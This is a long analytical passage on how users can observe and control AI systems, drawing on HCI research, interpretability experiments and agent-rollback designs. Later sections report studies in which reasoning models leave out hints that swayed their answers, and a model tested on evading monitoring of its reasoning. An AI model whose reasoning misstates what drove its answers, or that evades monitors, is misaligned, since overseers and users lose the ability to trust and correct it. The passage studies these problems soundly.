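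*Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)* (Mann, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) repeats the six properties as requirements for technology "in service of people and planet", with AI-powered eyeglasses as its main example. It redefines observable technology as technology that we can sense and understand, and controllable technology as technology that "senses us in a way that serves us and our environment". Technology that serves people must then be controllable, but only because the definition of "controllable" includes serving them. The list no longer mentions the user's power to take over, which is what "controllable" meant in 2001 and which a user could check by pressing a button.

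### The Digital Lightswitch

Mann made an art installation, the *Digital Lightswitch*, to show how a machine behaves when its feedback is poor. A single button toggles a light. The system waits a random 3 to 5 seconds before responding, and it loses about 10 per cent of presses. Mann wrote that users would often press once, see no effect and press again, which turned the light back off before it had time to come on.

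We can work out how much damage the second press does. Suppose the light is off and each press has a 90 per cent chance of registering, whatever happens to the others. A user who presses once and waits gets light 90 per cent of the time. If she presses twice in quick succession, the light stays on only if exactly one press registers:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

In 81 per cent of cases both presses register and cancel each other, and in the remaining 1 per cent neither does. Her impatience has cut her chance of success from 90 to 18 per cent. More generally, the light ends up on if an odd number of presses registers, which after *n* quick presses has probability

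*P*(*n*) = [1 − (−0.8)ⁿ] / 2.

That is 76 per cent for three presses and 30 per cent for four. The result gets closer to a coin toss as she presses more often.

Suppose the switch now has a lamp that never fails and flashes the moment a press registers. The user presses until she sees the flash, then stops. Her chance of success within two tries is 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent, and within three tries 99.9 per cent. The switch is as slow and unreliable as before, but she no longer has to guess whether a press has registered.

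She could do equally well without the lamp if she knew the delay never exceeds 5 seconds. She would press, wait 5 seconds and press again only if the room was still dark. This also gives her a 99 per cent chance of success within two tries, though it may take up to 10 seconds. Waiting is safe because nothing gets worse in the meantime.

The designer could instead replace the single button with separate "on" and "off" buttons. A second press of "on" would then do no harm, and two quick presses would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The user would need no lamp and wouldn't have to know about the delay. This repairs the switch by improving control, without making anything more visible, so Mann's description of the installation as a failure of sousveillance is only partly right. The delay does hide the effect of a press, but the lost presses are a fault in the path from the user to the machine,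 and the toggle makes repeating a command dangerous.

Mann adjusted the delay and the losses to cause as much frustration as possible, and he reported no measurements of what visitors did. The installation memorably illustrates a familiar annoyance, but it provides no evidence of how often people press twice or how long they will wait before they do.

### Sousveillant systems

By 2017 Mann was using the name "sousveillant systems" for machines that show users their internal computational states, so that a user can enter the feedback loop wherever and whenever she likes. He treated scientific instruments as a special case. A scientist who doesn't understand how an instrument produces its data can't properly judge a discovery she makes with it.

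In *Sousveillant Cities and Media*, Mann, Havens and colleagues explained the idea by comparing a bicycle with a car. A bicycle responds at once to the pedals and brakes, and the rider feels the response directly. When it breaks, she can usually see why and fix it. A modern car is far more sensitive to its driver, and some cars pass records of her speed and braking to insurers or the police, but the average driver has little idea what is happening inside it. They also claimed that "feedback delayed is feedback denied". That slogan is fair to the *Digital Lightswitch* but too strong as a general rule, because the user who waited 5 seconds between presses got the light on despite the delayed feedback.

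Mann and colleagues conceded that not everyone can understand everything about how the world works, or wants to. They asked that at least some people outside the manufacturer be able to understand each technology, because a company that is the only judge of its own product has a conflict of interest. This is more practical than having every user inspect every machine, but an independent engineer who can read a car's software may take months to discover a dangerous fault, and a driver needs to know immediately if her brakes are failing.

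They scorned the "check engine" light as an "idiot light", since some drivers want to understand their engines intimately. Those drivers have a reasonable complaint if the manufacturer gives them nothing else. But a driver who can't interpret engine data may find one light that means she should visit a garage more useful than a screen full of readings. Vian Bakir raised the same difficulty about people who resist the monitoring of their personal data. In DATA-PSST's *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014), she asked whether such people needed to be technically very literate and, if so, what hope there was for the masses, including herself.

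Mann and colleagues also wrote that people can trust machines more when the machines reveal their internal state. They gave no evidence for this, and it isn't always true. For example, a display showing that a brake pad is worn helps a driver by giving her good reason to trust her car less.

### Objections to the case for sousveillance

The philosopher John Danaher examined Mann's wider argument in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He reviewed two of Mann's papers on sousveillance, one written with Mir Adnan Ali, but did not discuss humanistic intelligence. He called the papers strangely written and poorly focused, and found some of their arguments opaque and incomplete, so he reconstructed the main ones as charitably as he could.

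Ali and Mann defined surveillance as monitoring by someone in a position of authority, and they took authority to include a legitimate right to impose one's will. Danaher objected that the most troubling watchers are often those who have the power but not the right. If surveillance is legitimate by definition, it is hard to see what is objectionable about it. He suggested dropping legitimacy from the definition and keeping only the ability to impose one's will.

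Danaher also questioned Ali and Mann's economic argument that recording makes people safer to deal with, because anyone who breaks a promise can expect the other side to produce proof. On their account, more people would then risk exchanges that benefit both sides. Danaher replied that some exchanges depend on a show of trust. Two chief executives negotiating a merger might each want the other to turn off the recorder, and the deal might collapse if one refused. The net benefit depends on whether recording enables more valuable deals than it prevents.

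Ali and Mann expected few deals to fail, since people would get used to being recorded as the practice spread. Danaher found this circular. Ali and Mann argued elsewhere that recording would spread because it was economically beneficial, but it is beneficial only if people are willing to deal with someone who records them. People do get used to cameras that authorities install without asking anyone, but a person who wants to record a negotiation needs the other side to keep negotiating.

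Danaher suggested a better reason to worry about one-sided watching, drawn from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as not living under another's arbitrary power. If someone watches us constantly and can punish us, we become cautious and ingratiating even if the punishment never comes. This supplies some of what Mann's 2016 argument lacked, because it explains why an employer's hidden camera may harm a worker who never learns what it recorded, while a motion sensor in a toilet usually harms nobody. But since the explanation depends on the watcher's power over the person watched, it gives no general reason to think that a machine must reveal its state in order to serve its user.

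### Predicting how a person moves a pointer

Researchers in human-computer interaction have also used closed loops to make narrower claims that they can test against data. Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction*, studied a person moving a mouse pointer to a target. The traditional tool for this task is Fitts' law, which predicts how long the movement will take:

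*MT* = *a* + *b* · log₂(*D*/*W* + 1).

Here *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from data. For a target 1 centimetre wide, the logarithm is 3 at a distance of 7 centimetres and 4 at 15 centimetres, so the longer movement takes an extra *b* seconds. The law predicts only the total time, not the pointer's route, its speed at each moment or the person's corrections along the way.

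Optimal feedback control, a theory from research on human movement, fills in these details. Fischer and colleagues treated the user's body and the computer as a single dynamical system. Her muscle signals are the inputs, and she estimates the state, which includes the pointer's position and speed, from imperfect observations. The theory assumes that she chooses her muscle signals to keep some cost as low as possible. A simple version of the cost adds up, over the whole movement,

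(distance from target)² + *r* · (effort)².

If *r* is large, she saves effort and arrives late. Stronger muscle signals also have more random error, so faster movements tend to be less accurate. One part of the model estimates the state and another acts on the estimate, as in the control systems of the 1960s.

The theory also predicts which errors people will leave uncorrected. The movement researchers Todorov and Jordan had found that people correct a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Someone reaching for a wide button, for example, has no reason to steer back towards its exact centre. Similarly, the operator in the earlier example could safely ignore a quantity that shrank by itself.

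Fischer and colleagues compared several models with an existing dataset of one-dimensional mouse movements. In one baseline, the pointer is a weight pulled to the target by a damped spring. In another, the person plans the smoothest possible path in advance and follows it without feedback. Versions of optimal feedback control that included random errors matched the average movement significantly better than either baseline. One of these versions also reproduced how much a user's movements varied from trial to trial, and was better at this than a recent model in which control is intermittent.

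This is evidence that a closed-loop model can describe a person using a computer. It doesn't isolate the contribution of feedback, because the models also differed in how they treated effort, random error and the mechanics of movement. The researchers also fitted each model's parameters to the behaviour it was meant to explain. One successful version requires the movement's duration as an input, but nobody knows this in advance in most real tasks.

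The model assumes the two things Mann asked for. Its user can always see the pointer, if imperfectly, and can always move it. A designer might use such a model to estimate how a slower mouse would change the movement, but not to find out whether the button was worth clicking, because the model takes the target as given.

### One loop shared by a person and an AI

Unlike a mouse pointer, an AI assistant gathers information, applies its own criteria and acts. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) therefore described the person and the AI as two control loops joined in a single task. Each loop has an input function that forms a picture of the situation, a reference function that compares that picture with how things should be, and an output function that acts on the difference.

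In the calendar example, the assistant's input is the list of appointments, and the woman also knows that her client took weeks to agree to a call. The assistant's reference may be a rule that minimises clashes, while hers is a sense of which relationships matter. The assistant's outputs include moving meetings and sending invitations, and she can telephone the client and apologise.

Schrills and Franke proposed three qualities for describing how well the two loops fit together. "Input adequacy" means that the person and the AI together have enough information, even if neither has all of it, and that it is accurate enough for the task. In emergency care, for example, software may predict a patient's needs from health data while a nurse realises that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need more help than predicted.

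"Reference consonance" means that the aims and methods of the user and the machine don't contradict each other. They need not be identical. One may represent a journey by its length and the other by its arrival time. Mann's six properties don't include reference consonance. A machine could be visible, responsive and easy to override while its software pursued an aim that its user didn't share, such as keeping her on a website for as long as possible. She could correct each result she disliked, but she would have to keep doing so until somebody changed the aim.

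"Output operativity" means that each side's output enables the other to act in a way that benefits the task. Schrills and Franke compared two messages from a home energy system. "High tariff now" is accurate but not very useful. A suggestion to run the dishwasher at 22:00 and save an estimated €0.34 lets the householder decide immediately. The householder's output can also fall short, as when she tells the system to warm a room that has no connected heater.

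They also described smaller loops within the large one. A person has a preferred level of each quality and acts when she senses a shortfall, perhaps by supplying a missing document or changing a setting. She then checks whether the problem has gone. This explains much everyday behaviour with AI systems, but she starts correcting only once she senses a shortfall. If the calendar assistant reports that it has resolved three conflicts, and she assumes it had the information about the client, she will see no reason to add anything.

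The evidence so far consists of earlier studies that Schrills and Franke reinterpreted. Apps that warned people of possible exposure to COVID-19 calculated risk from Bluetooth signal strength, the length of contact and likely infectiousness. Users added information the apps lacked, such as whether they had worn masks or met indoors. Programmers who use AI assistants run tests and consult documentation to make up for the assistant's incomplete information about their project. People reject automated advice to change something they can't, such as their age. These findings fit the model, but the studies did not test it. Almost any complaint about an AI system could be described afterwards as a lack of information, a conflict of aims or an unhelpful output.

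Schrills and Franke presented the model as a conceptual framework and a guide for designers, not as a validated predictive theory. They left open whether the three qualities are really separate, how to measure them and whether they predict anything that established measures of trust or workload do not. The definitions make the model harder to test because words such as "sufficient" and "beneficial" already imply success. If a task goes badly, we can always say that the information must have been insufficient. A proper test would have to rate an assistant on each quality before anyone knew the outcome of the task, then check whether the ratings predicted when people stepped in and whether stepping in helped.

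## What a user must be able to see

A user won't correct a mistake she can't notice. A system is observable to her if she can tell, in time and with reasonable effort, what it is doing and whether that fits her aim. Kalman's formal definition of observability doesn't include her deadline, her effort or her aim.

Suppose the woman with the crowded calendar asks her assistant to arrange a visit on Thursday to the client whose call disappeared. It has to find a time, book a train and a hotel, and move any meeting that clashes. After twelve minutes and several dozen steps, it reports, "Your trip is booked." She now has to find out what it did while there is still time to correct it.

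### Records, weights and explanations

The assistant's developer could give the user a log, which is a time-stamped record of events, or a trace, which follows one request through all the programs that handled it. An entry might show that the assistant moved a budget meeting at 14:02, but not that moving it was a mistake. If the calendar software makes the entry when the meeting moves, the user can see the change without relying on the language model's description of its own work.

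She would learn even less about Thursday from the source code or the weights if they were published. A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds to text. They are usually the same for every customer. In Kalman's terms, they are part of the system's equations, but she wants to know its state, which also depends on her messages, her calendar and what the travel website returned.

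The assistant could also explain itself. "I moved the budget meeting because it looked flexible" is short, relevant and easy to understand, and it may be true. But a language model can produce an equally good sentence when it made the choice for other reasons, and she can't tell the two apart by reading them.

The definition suggests testing all of these by showing people a set of completed trips, some with a mistake, and counting how often they pick out the bad ones while there is still time to act. Asking whether they liked the display or felt they understood it does not measure whether they can spot mistakes in time.

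### Norman's gulfs and Nielsen's rule

In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), the psychologist Donald Norman divided an action into seven stages. The trip passes through them as follows.

| Stage | The trip |
|---|---|
| Forming the goal | She wants to repair her relationship with the client |
| Forming the intention | She decides to visit him on Thursday and to have the assistant arrange it |
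| Specifying the action | She works out what to type |
| Executing the action | She sends the request |
| Perceiving the state of the world | She reads "Your trip is booked" |
| Interpreting it | She wonders whether "booked" means paid for or only reserved |
| Evaluating the outcome | She checks whether a train that arrives at 11:40 gets her there before the client's lunch |

Norman's gulf of execution is the distance between what a person intends and what the system lets her do. His gulf of evaluation is the effort she needs to work out what state the system is in and whether that state matches her goal.

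A language model narrows the gulf of execution because a user can ask for a train booking in ordinary words instead of filling in a train company's forms. But it tends to widen the gulf of evaluation. If she had booked the train herself, she would have seen the price, the change at Sheffield and the refund conditions along the way. When the assistant books it, she has only a single sentence to go on unless it passes on those details. The assistant has also taken steps she didn't specify, such as moving the budget meeting, and she can't evaluate them unless it tells her about them.

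Norman offered the stages as an approximation and accepted that people skip some or start in the middle. They work better as a checklist for finding where a user will get stuck than as a theory of the mind.

In 1994, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen put "visibility of system status" first among his ten heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inspecting an interface. Under this heuristic, a system should always keep users informed about what is going on, through appropriate feedback within a reasonable time. Nielsen also gave rough limits for delays. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, and a wait of 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought. After about 10 seconds the user's attention wanders, so the system should show its progress.

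A twelve-minute task far exceeds the last of these limits. A spinning icon labelled "Working" technically satisfies the rule, because it shows that the program hasn't crashed. A progress bar would give her more information, but the assistant can't determine how many steps remain until it checks whether the 9:15 has any seats. A status line that distinguishes searching from buying would probably help her most, such as "Comparing trains, nothing bought yet" and later "About to buy a ticket with no refund". Nielsen leaves the designer to decide what is "appropriate" and "reasonable", much as Mann did with "reasonably practical".

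### What the photocopier could not detect

A machine can inform its user at every step and still mislead her because it has misidentified what she is doing. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman documented this in the 1980s at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where she filmed people using a large photocopier for the first time.

The users worked in pairs so that they would discuss aloud what they thought was happening. A computerised help system prompted them to describe the job, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document, then selected a plan for it and displayed the instructions one step at a time. The system tracked their progress through a few physical signs, such as a button press or a closed cover. It could not detect what they said, where they were looking or when they had stopped in confusion.

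In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman arranged the recordings in four columns. The first listed the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, and the second listed the actions it could detect. The third showed what the machine displayed, and the fourth gave the designers' reasons for displaying it. Only the middle two columns were available to both the users and the machine. The users had to guess why the machine displayed what it did, and the machine treated each action it detected as a step in the plan it had selected.

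When an instruction reappeared on the display, it could mean "do the same with the next page", but some users mistakenly thought their last attempt had failed. In what Suchman called a garden path, other users made a mistake that the sensors registered as the right next step. They took the display moving on as confirmation and discovered the mistake only later, when it was hard to trace. A colleague standing beside them would probably have caught it from their conversation.

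Suchman's objection went beyond this machine. Its designers had treated interaction as an exchange of signals about a plan, in which the user's action shows which step she has reached and the machine replies with the next one. Suchman argued that plans do not determine action this way. A canoeist may plan her route through rapids, but once in the water she responds to the current, and the plan mainly helps her start from a good position. The meaning of an action therefore depends on the circumstances, which people in conversation constantly use to notice and repair misunderstandings. More signals about the same plan would not have helped users who were doing something else.

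Her close study of a few recordings shows how such misunderstandings arise, but not how common they are. The psychologist Alonso Vera and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that programs that reason with symbols can also sense their surroundings and adjust their actions. They may well be right about planning, but a better planner would not have fixed the photocopier's problem, because its sensors could not distinguish the right step from the wrong one.

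An AI agent has much more information, since it can read the woman's email and ask her what she meant. In *Interacting with an Inferred World*, Blackwell placed Suchman among the 1980s critics who objected that AI software neglected social context, and argued that machine learning calls for a new criticism. Machine learning models draw on huge quantities of data about people, so the user may face a model that "purports to explain the user, yet cannot explain itself".

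To see what a system is doing, a user must also be able to see how it interpreted her replies. Suppose an assistant shows a user a train and a rearranged calendar together, and she replies "Fine" with only the train in mind. The assistant records both as approved. She would catch the mistake at once if it answered, "You have approved the 9:15 and the new time for the budget meeting."

### A model with nothing hidden

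*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people judge a model's output better when they can see how it works. The model was a linear regression that estimated apartment prices in New York, so the study provides little direct evidence about language models. But it is a cleaner test of disclosure than any that could be run on a modern system, because participants could read all of the model's weights on the screen.

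The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups used a model with either two or eight features and saw either its coefficients or only its estimates. A fifth group had no model. The apartments and the estimates were the same for everyone who had a model, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, these participants guessed the model's estimate for each of twelve more, saw the actual estimate and then gave their own.

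People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model as a black box, even though participants would have done better, on average, to accept the model's estimates for ordinary apartments than to adjust them.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual combination, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated estimate than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

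In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before learning that there was a model, and seeing the coefficients no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, about half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model, but with it there was no significant difference.

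Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the coefficients had overloaded people, so they did not notice how strange the apartment was. The fourth experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the warning also hinted that the estimate might be wrong. Either way, a note that this connection leaves her four minutes to change might help the woman more than a full account of how the assistant ranks trains.

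### Whether explanations expose wrong answers

Language models give their explanations in sentences, which are easier to read than coefficients and may be more persuasive. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious AI system that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. When the answer was right and had no sources, adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent.

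According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), explanations also increased reliance on wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced it. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. Contradictions like this appeared in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and in none of the twelve for right answers. A reader who found one had good reason to reject the answer, but most explanations for wrong answers contained none.

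Palod and colleagues then compared several kinds of explanation, using problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
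|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, people who read the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and accepted wrong ones at the same rate. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning is persuasive without being informative, and makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, although that argument only slightly increased acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw arguments for and against were best at spotting wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these. The gap between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent is about one standard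 error, so it could easily be chance.

In 83 per cent of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote that argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

People's preferences were again a poor guide in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), which compared six layouts for the same solution, with errors planted in some cases. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the error 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7 per cent of the correct solutions. With a layout that stated a plan and then carried it out, they located the error only 57.1 per cent of the time and wrongly reported one in 19.2 per cent of the correct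 solutions. Yet 26 per cent of the 50 participants named the planned layout as their favourite, while 22 per cent named the plain one. That is a difference of only two people, and each accuracy figure rests on fewer than 50 judgements, but participants evidently did not notice how much worse they did with the planned layout.

This is a reason for caution about user ratings such as those in Schröppel (2026), *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Schröppel's system divides reasoning into self-contained steps that a user can check and correct separately, and users rated it as significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. The design is sensible because it gives people something specific to check, as do sources and warnings about odd cases, which helped in the other experiments. For the trip, this is a reason to show the woman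 the ticket, with its times and conditions, rather than a paragraph about why the assistant chose it.

### Written reasoning and what drives the answer

Developers train reasoning models to write intermediate text before they answer. That text is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. An assistant booking a work trip might write that it picked a hotel because it is near the client's office, when a "recommended" label on the booking site decided the choice. The hotel may be good, but the user would want to know about the label before she let the assistant book all her travel.

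*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, and a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

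*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more favourable result: three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That test used only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models and found that they almost never mentioned a hint without being asked. Hints that appealed to the user's preferences had the most influence on answers, and the models mentioned them least, which is a problem for an assistant meant to please one user.

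When Mehta asked the models directly, they acknowledged the hints, and Mehta concluded that they had noticed the hints but left them out. This inference is weak because models that were required to report hints also reported some that didn't exist. An acknowledgement on request may therefore reflect the question more than anything that happened earlier.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, in which researchers ask the model for an answer without any reasoning, paraphrase the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed it.

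Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps. They stopped a model after each step of a maths solution and had it finish the solution 50 times from that point. Let *V* be the probability of reaching the original final answer from just before a step, and *Q* the probability from just after it. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

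*A* = *Q* − *V*.

Two steps in a model's solution can look alike but differ greatly in importance. In one solution, the model twice stopped to check its work, in very similar words. The first check, of the problem's setup, changed nothing. The second, of one point's coordinates, found a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 0.52 to 0.94. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best achievable score. Extra training helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Because the judges were language models and the solutions came from small models, these results don't measure what a person could learn from a current assistant.

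Du and colleagues also reported that switching on a small model's reasoning mode raised from 24 to 61 per cent the share of solutions likely to succeed from the first step. They took this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 runs included all the reasoning after the first step, so the result supports only the weaker claim that success did not depend on one particular line of reasoning.

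AI companies also read a model's reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which shows that a newer model's reasoning isn't necessarily easier to monitor. The finding isn't evidence that Astra routinely misleads its users, because it comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the same document reports better behaviour overall. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Users already see less of the reasoning than the companies do. As Palod and colleagues pointed out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what appears to be a summary.

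The woman can still use the assistant's written reasoning. If it gives 11:40 as the train's arrival time, she can check that against the ticket, whatever led the assistant to pick that train. For this, the reasoning only needs to contain claims specific enough to check. But she can use it to learn what influenced the choice of hotel only if it is faithful, and the experiments with hints give little reason to assume that it is. A log of the search results would at least show her that the "recommended" label was there, though not whether it affected the choice.

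### Seeing a system and governing it

A user who learns that hotels pay for a label on a booking site still can't make the site give up the practice. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, makes this point about algorithms in general. It argues that the ideal of transparency assumes that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it gives people the power to hold someone responsible. Either step can fail. Disclosure may reach people who can't act on it, or bury the important fact among many others. A system may also change before anyone has finished studying it.

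Ananny and Crawford also doubted that there is a single place to look. The hotel may be at the top of the woman's list because of the language model, the booking site's ranking, a contract between two companies and the clicks of earlier customers. Examining any one of these alone would not show how they affect each other, so Ananny and Crawford recommended looking across such systems as well as inside them.

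Their argument is a good reason not to treat disclosure as enough, but a much weaker reason to do without it, since people can't complain to a regulator about a paid label they don't know exists. Visibility may also be most useful to people other than the user. In the apartment experiments, ordinary participants who saw the coefficients were often worse at catching the bathroom error. But the researchers had used the same coefficients to design that test, and they noted that a black-box model would have been harder to analyse.

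*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) includes this division of labour in a design rule. Other people, as well as the AI system, should help explain the system's behaviour, and each user should be able to choose how much detail she sees. The explanations should also cover whose interests shaped the system's design, training and selection. In the woman's office, a colleague in the IT department might discover that the booking site sells its labels and warn everyone who uses the assistant. He could also examine how the assistant chooses hotels in general, but he wouldn't know that this client always leaves for lunch at noon, so she would still have to see the arrival time herself.

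## What a user must be able to change

A user who finds the wrong arrival time on her ticket still needs a way to change the booking. A system is controllable by her if she can direct, correct, stop or undo what it does, with the effect she intends. She doesn't have to be able to steer it into every possible state, as Kalman's test requires, because she has no wish to. But she must be able to think of a suitable command and give it in time, which Kalman's test doesn't cover.

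Suppose the woman's assistant can now send email, and she asks it to tell everyone about her trip on Thursday. It finds 20 people and starts emailing them. She may want to set its goal, limit its scope, correct it midway, stop it, undo what it has done or change how it behaves in the future. An assistant can let her do some of these things without letting her do the others.

### Six kinds of control over an email

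A user types "Tell everyone about Thursday". She means the colleagues whose meetings have moved, but the assistant may include the client, who would learn that she postponed a budget meeting to see him. She therefore needs a chance to correct the assistant's reading of her goal before it sends anything. *AgentClick* (2026) describes software that first shows the user an agent's plan or email draft and lets her rewrite it and give a reason. The paper demonstrates the software on three tasks but doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch with it.

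A user can limit the scope of an AI system's actions through an instruction, such as "only write to people inside the company", or through a permission, such as a mail server that blocks messages to outside addresses. The instruction works only if the model follows it. The mail server blocks outside messages even if the model ignores the instruction, but it also blocks any that the user wants to send.

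A user who has asked an assistant to send 20 messages about a budget meeting may notice after six that it has given the wrong time. Her correction has to apply to the remaining 14, including any that the model is already writing. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that numbers each version of the user's instructions and discards any action the model proposed under an older version. This does not correct the six messages already sent.

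Stopping the assistant has the same limit. If it sends a message every two seconds and the user takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, five more messages will have gone out. Stopping is also not always safe. If the messages are correct and she stops the assistant after 12 of the 20 out of general unease, 12 people will follow the new schedule and eight will follow the old one.

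She may also want the assistant to always ask her before writing to this client. It will probably reply that it has noted this, but she can't tell from the reply whether it has stored a rule that will still apply next week.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Yang and colleagues sorted an agent's actions into three classes. The user can fully undo a reversible action, such as writing a draft. A compensatable action has a lasting effect that another action can offset, such as sending a cancellation after a mistaken invitation. Nothing can restore the situation after an irreversible action, such as a completed payment. Before TaskVM rolls anything back, it lists what it can restore and marks what it can't.

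This sorting is difficult for email because pressing the same send button can be compensatable or irreversible, depending on the message. A second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of an attached company salary list. Software that classifies actions by the button the assistant presses will get one of these cases wrong.

The "undo send" feature in some email programs avoids the problem by holding each message for a few seconds before sending it. With a 30-second delay, the woman who needs ten seconds to notice a mistake can still withdraw all the messages written in the meantime. Delay did great harm in Mann's *Digital Lightswitch*, but here the user can see the pending message and loses almost nothing by waiting. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI in virtual and augmented reality, uses the same method. In one example, an AI drafts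 a queue of routes for air traffic, and the manager can reverse any clearance "before transmission".

Rollback is rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6 per cent. These mechanisms include restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, and the survey found the last of these rarer still. The survey counted publications, so rollback may be more or less common in commercial products.

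### Doing the work or delegating it

She could avoid most of these difficulties by writing the 20 emails herself. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the choice between doing a task directly and delegating it to software at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, in which the user sees the objects she is working on and acts on them by pointing. Her actions are quick, small and reversible, and she sees their effects at once. For example, when she drags a file into a folder, she can see where it went and drag it back. Shneiderman argued that such interfaces are comprehensible, predictable and controllable, and that they leave the user responsible for the result.

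Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory defended software agents, programs that learn users' interests and act for them, sometimes while they are away. She argued that people had more to keep track of than they could manage by pointing and clicking, and that much of it changed without any action on their part. She accepted that users had to understand their agents and feel in control of them.

Shneiderman's and Maes's positions were closer than their debate suggested. In a note for an MIT course, Knouf pointed out that Maes wanted the agent's results to be visible rather than the agent itself, so its user would still need direct manipulation to work with them. He also observed that Shneiderman's examples came from highly structured domains, where a designer can lay everything out on a screen. The 20 drafts fit both descriptions. The assistant can write them, and the woman can then scan the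 list and delete the one addressed to the client.

Sending was an awkward case for Shneiderman too. A person who writes a message and clicks "Send" gets quick, visible feedback but can't take the message back. Direct manipulation gives her a good chance to check it first, but she has to do the work herself.

### When to act, ask or wait

An assistant that drafts everything and sends nothing is safe, but its user must still decide whether to send each draft. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz looked for a way to combine automation with direct manipulation. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read a person's email, estimated whether she wanted to arrange a meeting, and could then offer to help. Horvitz proposed that such a system should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's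 value multiplied by its probability.

Let *p* be the probability that the woman wants a certain message sent. Suppose that sending it is worth 10 if she does and −30 if she doesn't. Waiting is worth 0, and a question costs her 1 in interruption, after which the assistant does as she says. The expected values are

act: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30; ask: 10*p* − 1; wait: 0.

Asking is better than waiting when *p* is above 0.1. Sending without asking is better than asking when 40*p* − 30 is greater than 10*p* − 1, which happens when *p* is above 29/30, or about 0.97. The assistant should therefore wait below 0.1, ask between 0.1 and 0.97, and send without asking above that. If it couldn't ask, it would send everything above 0.75, so being able to ask prevents many bad guesses.

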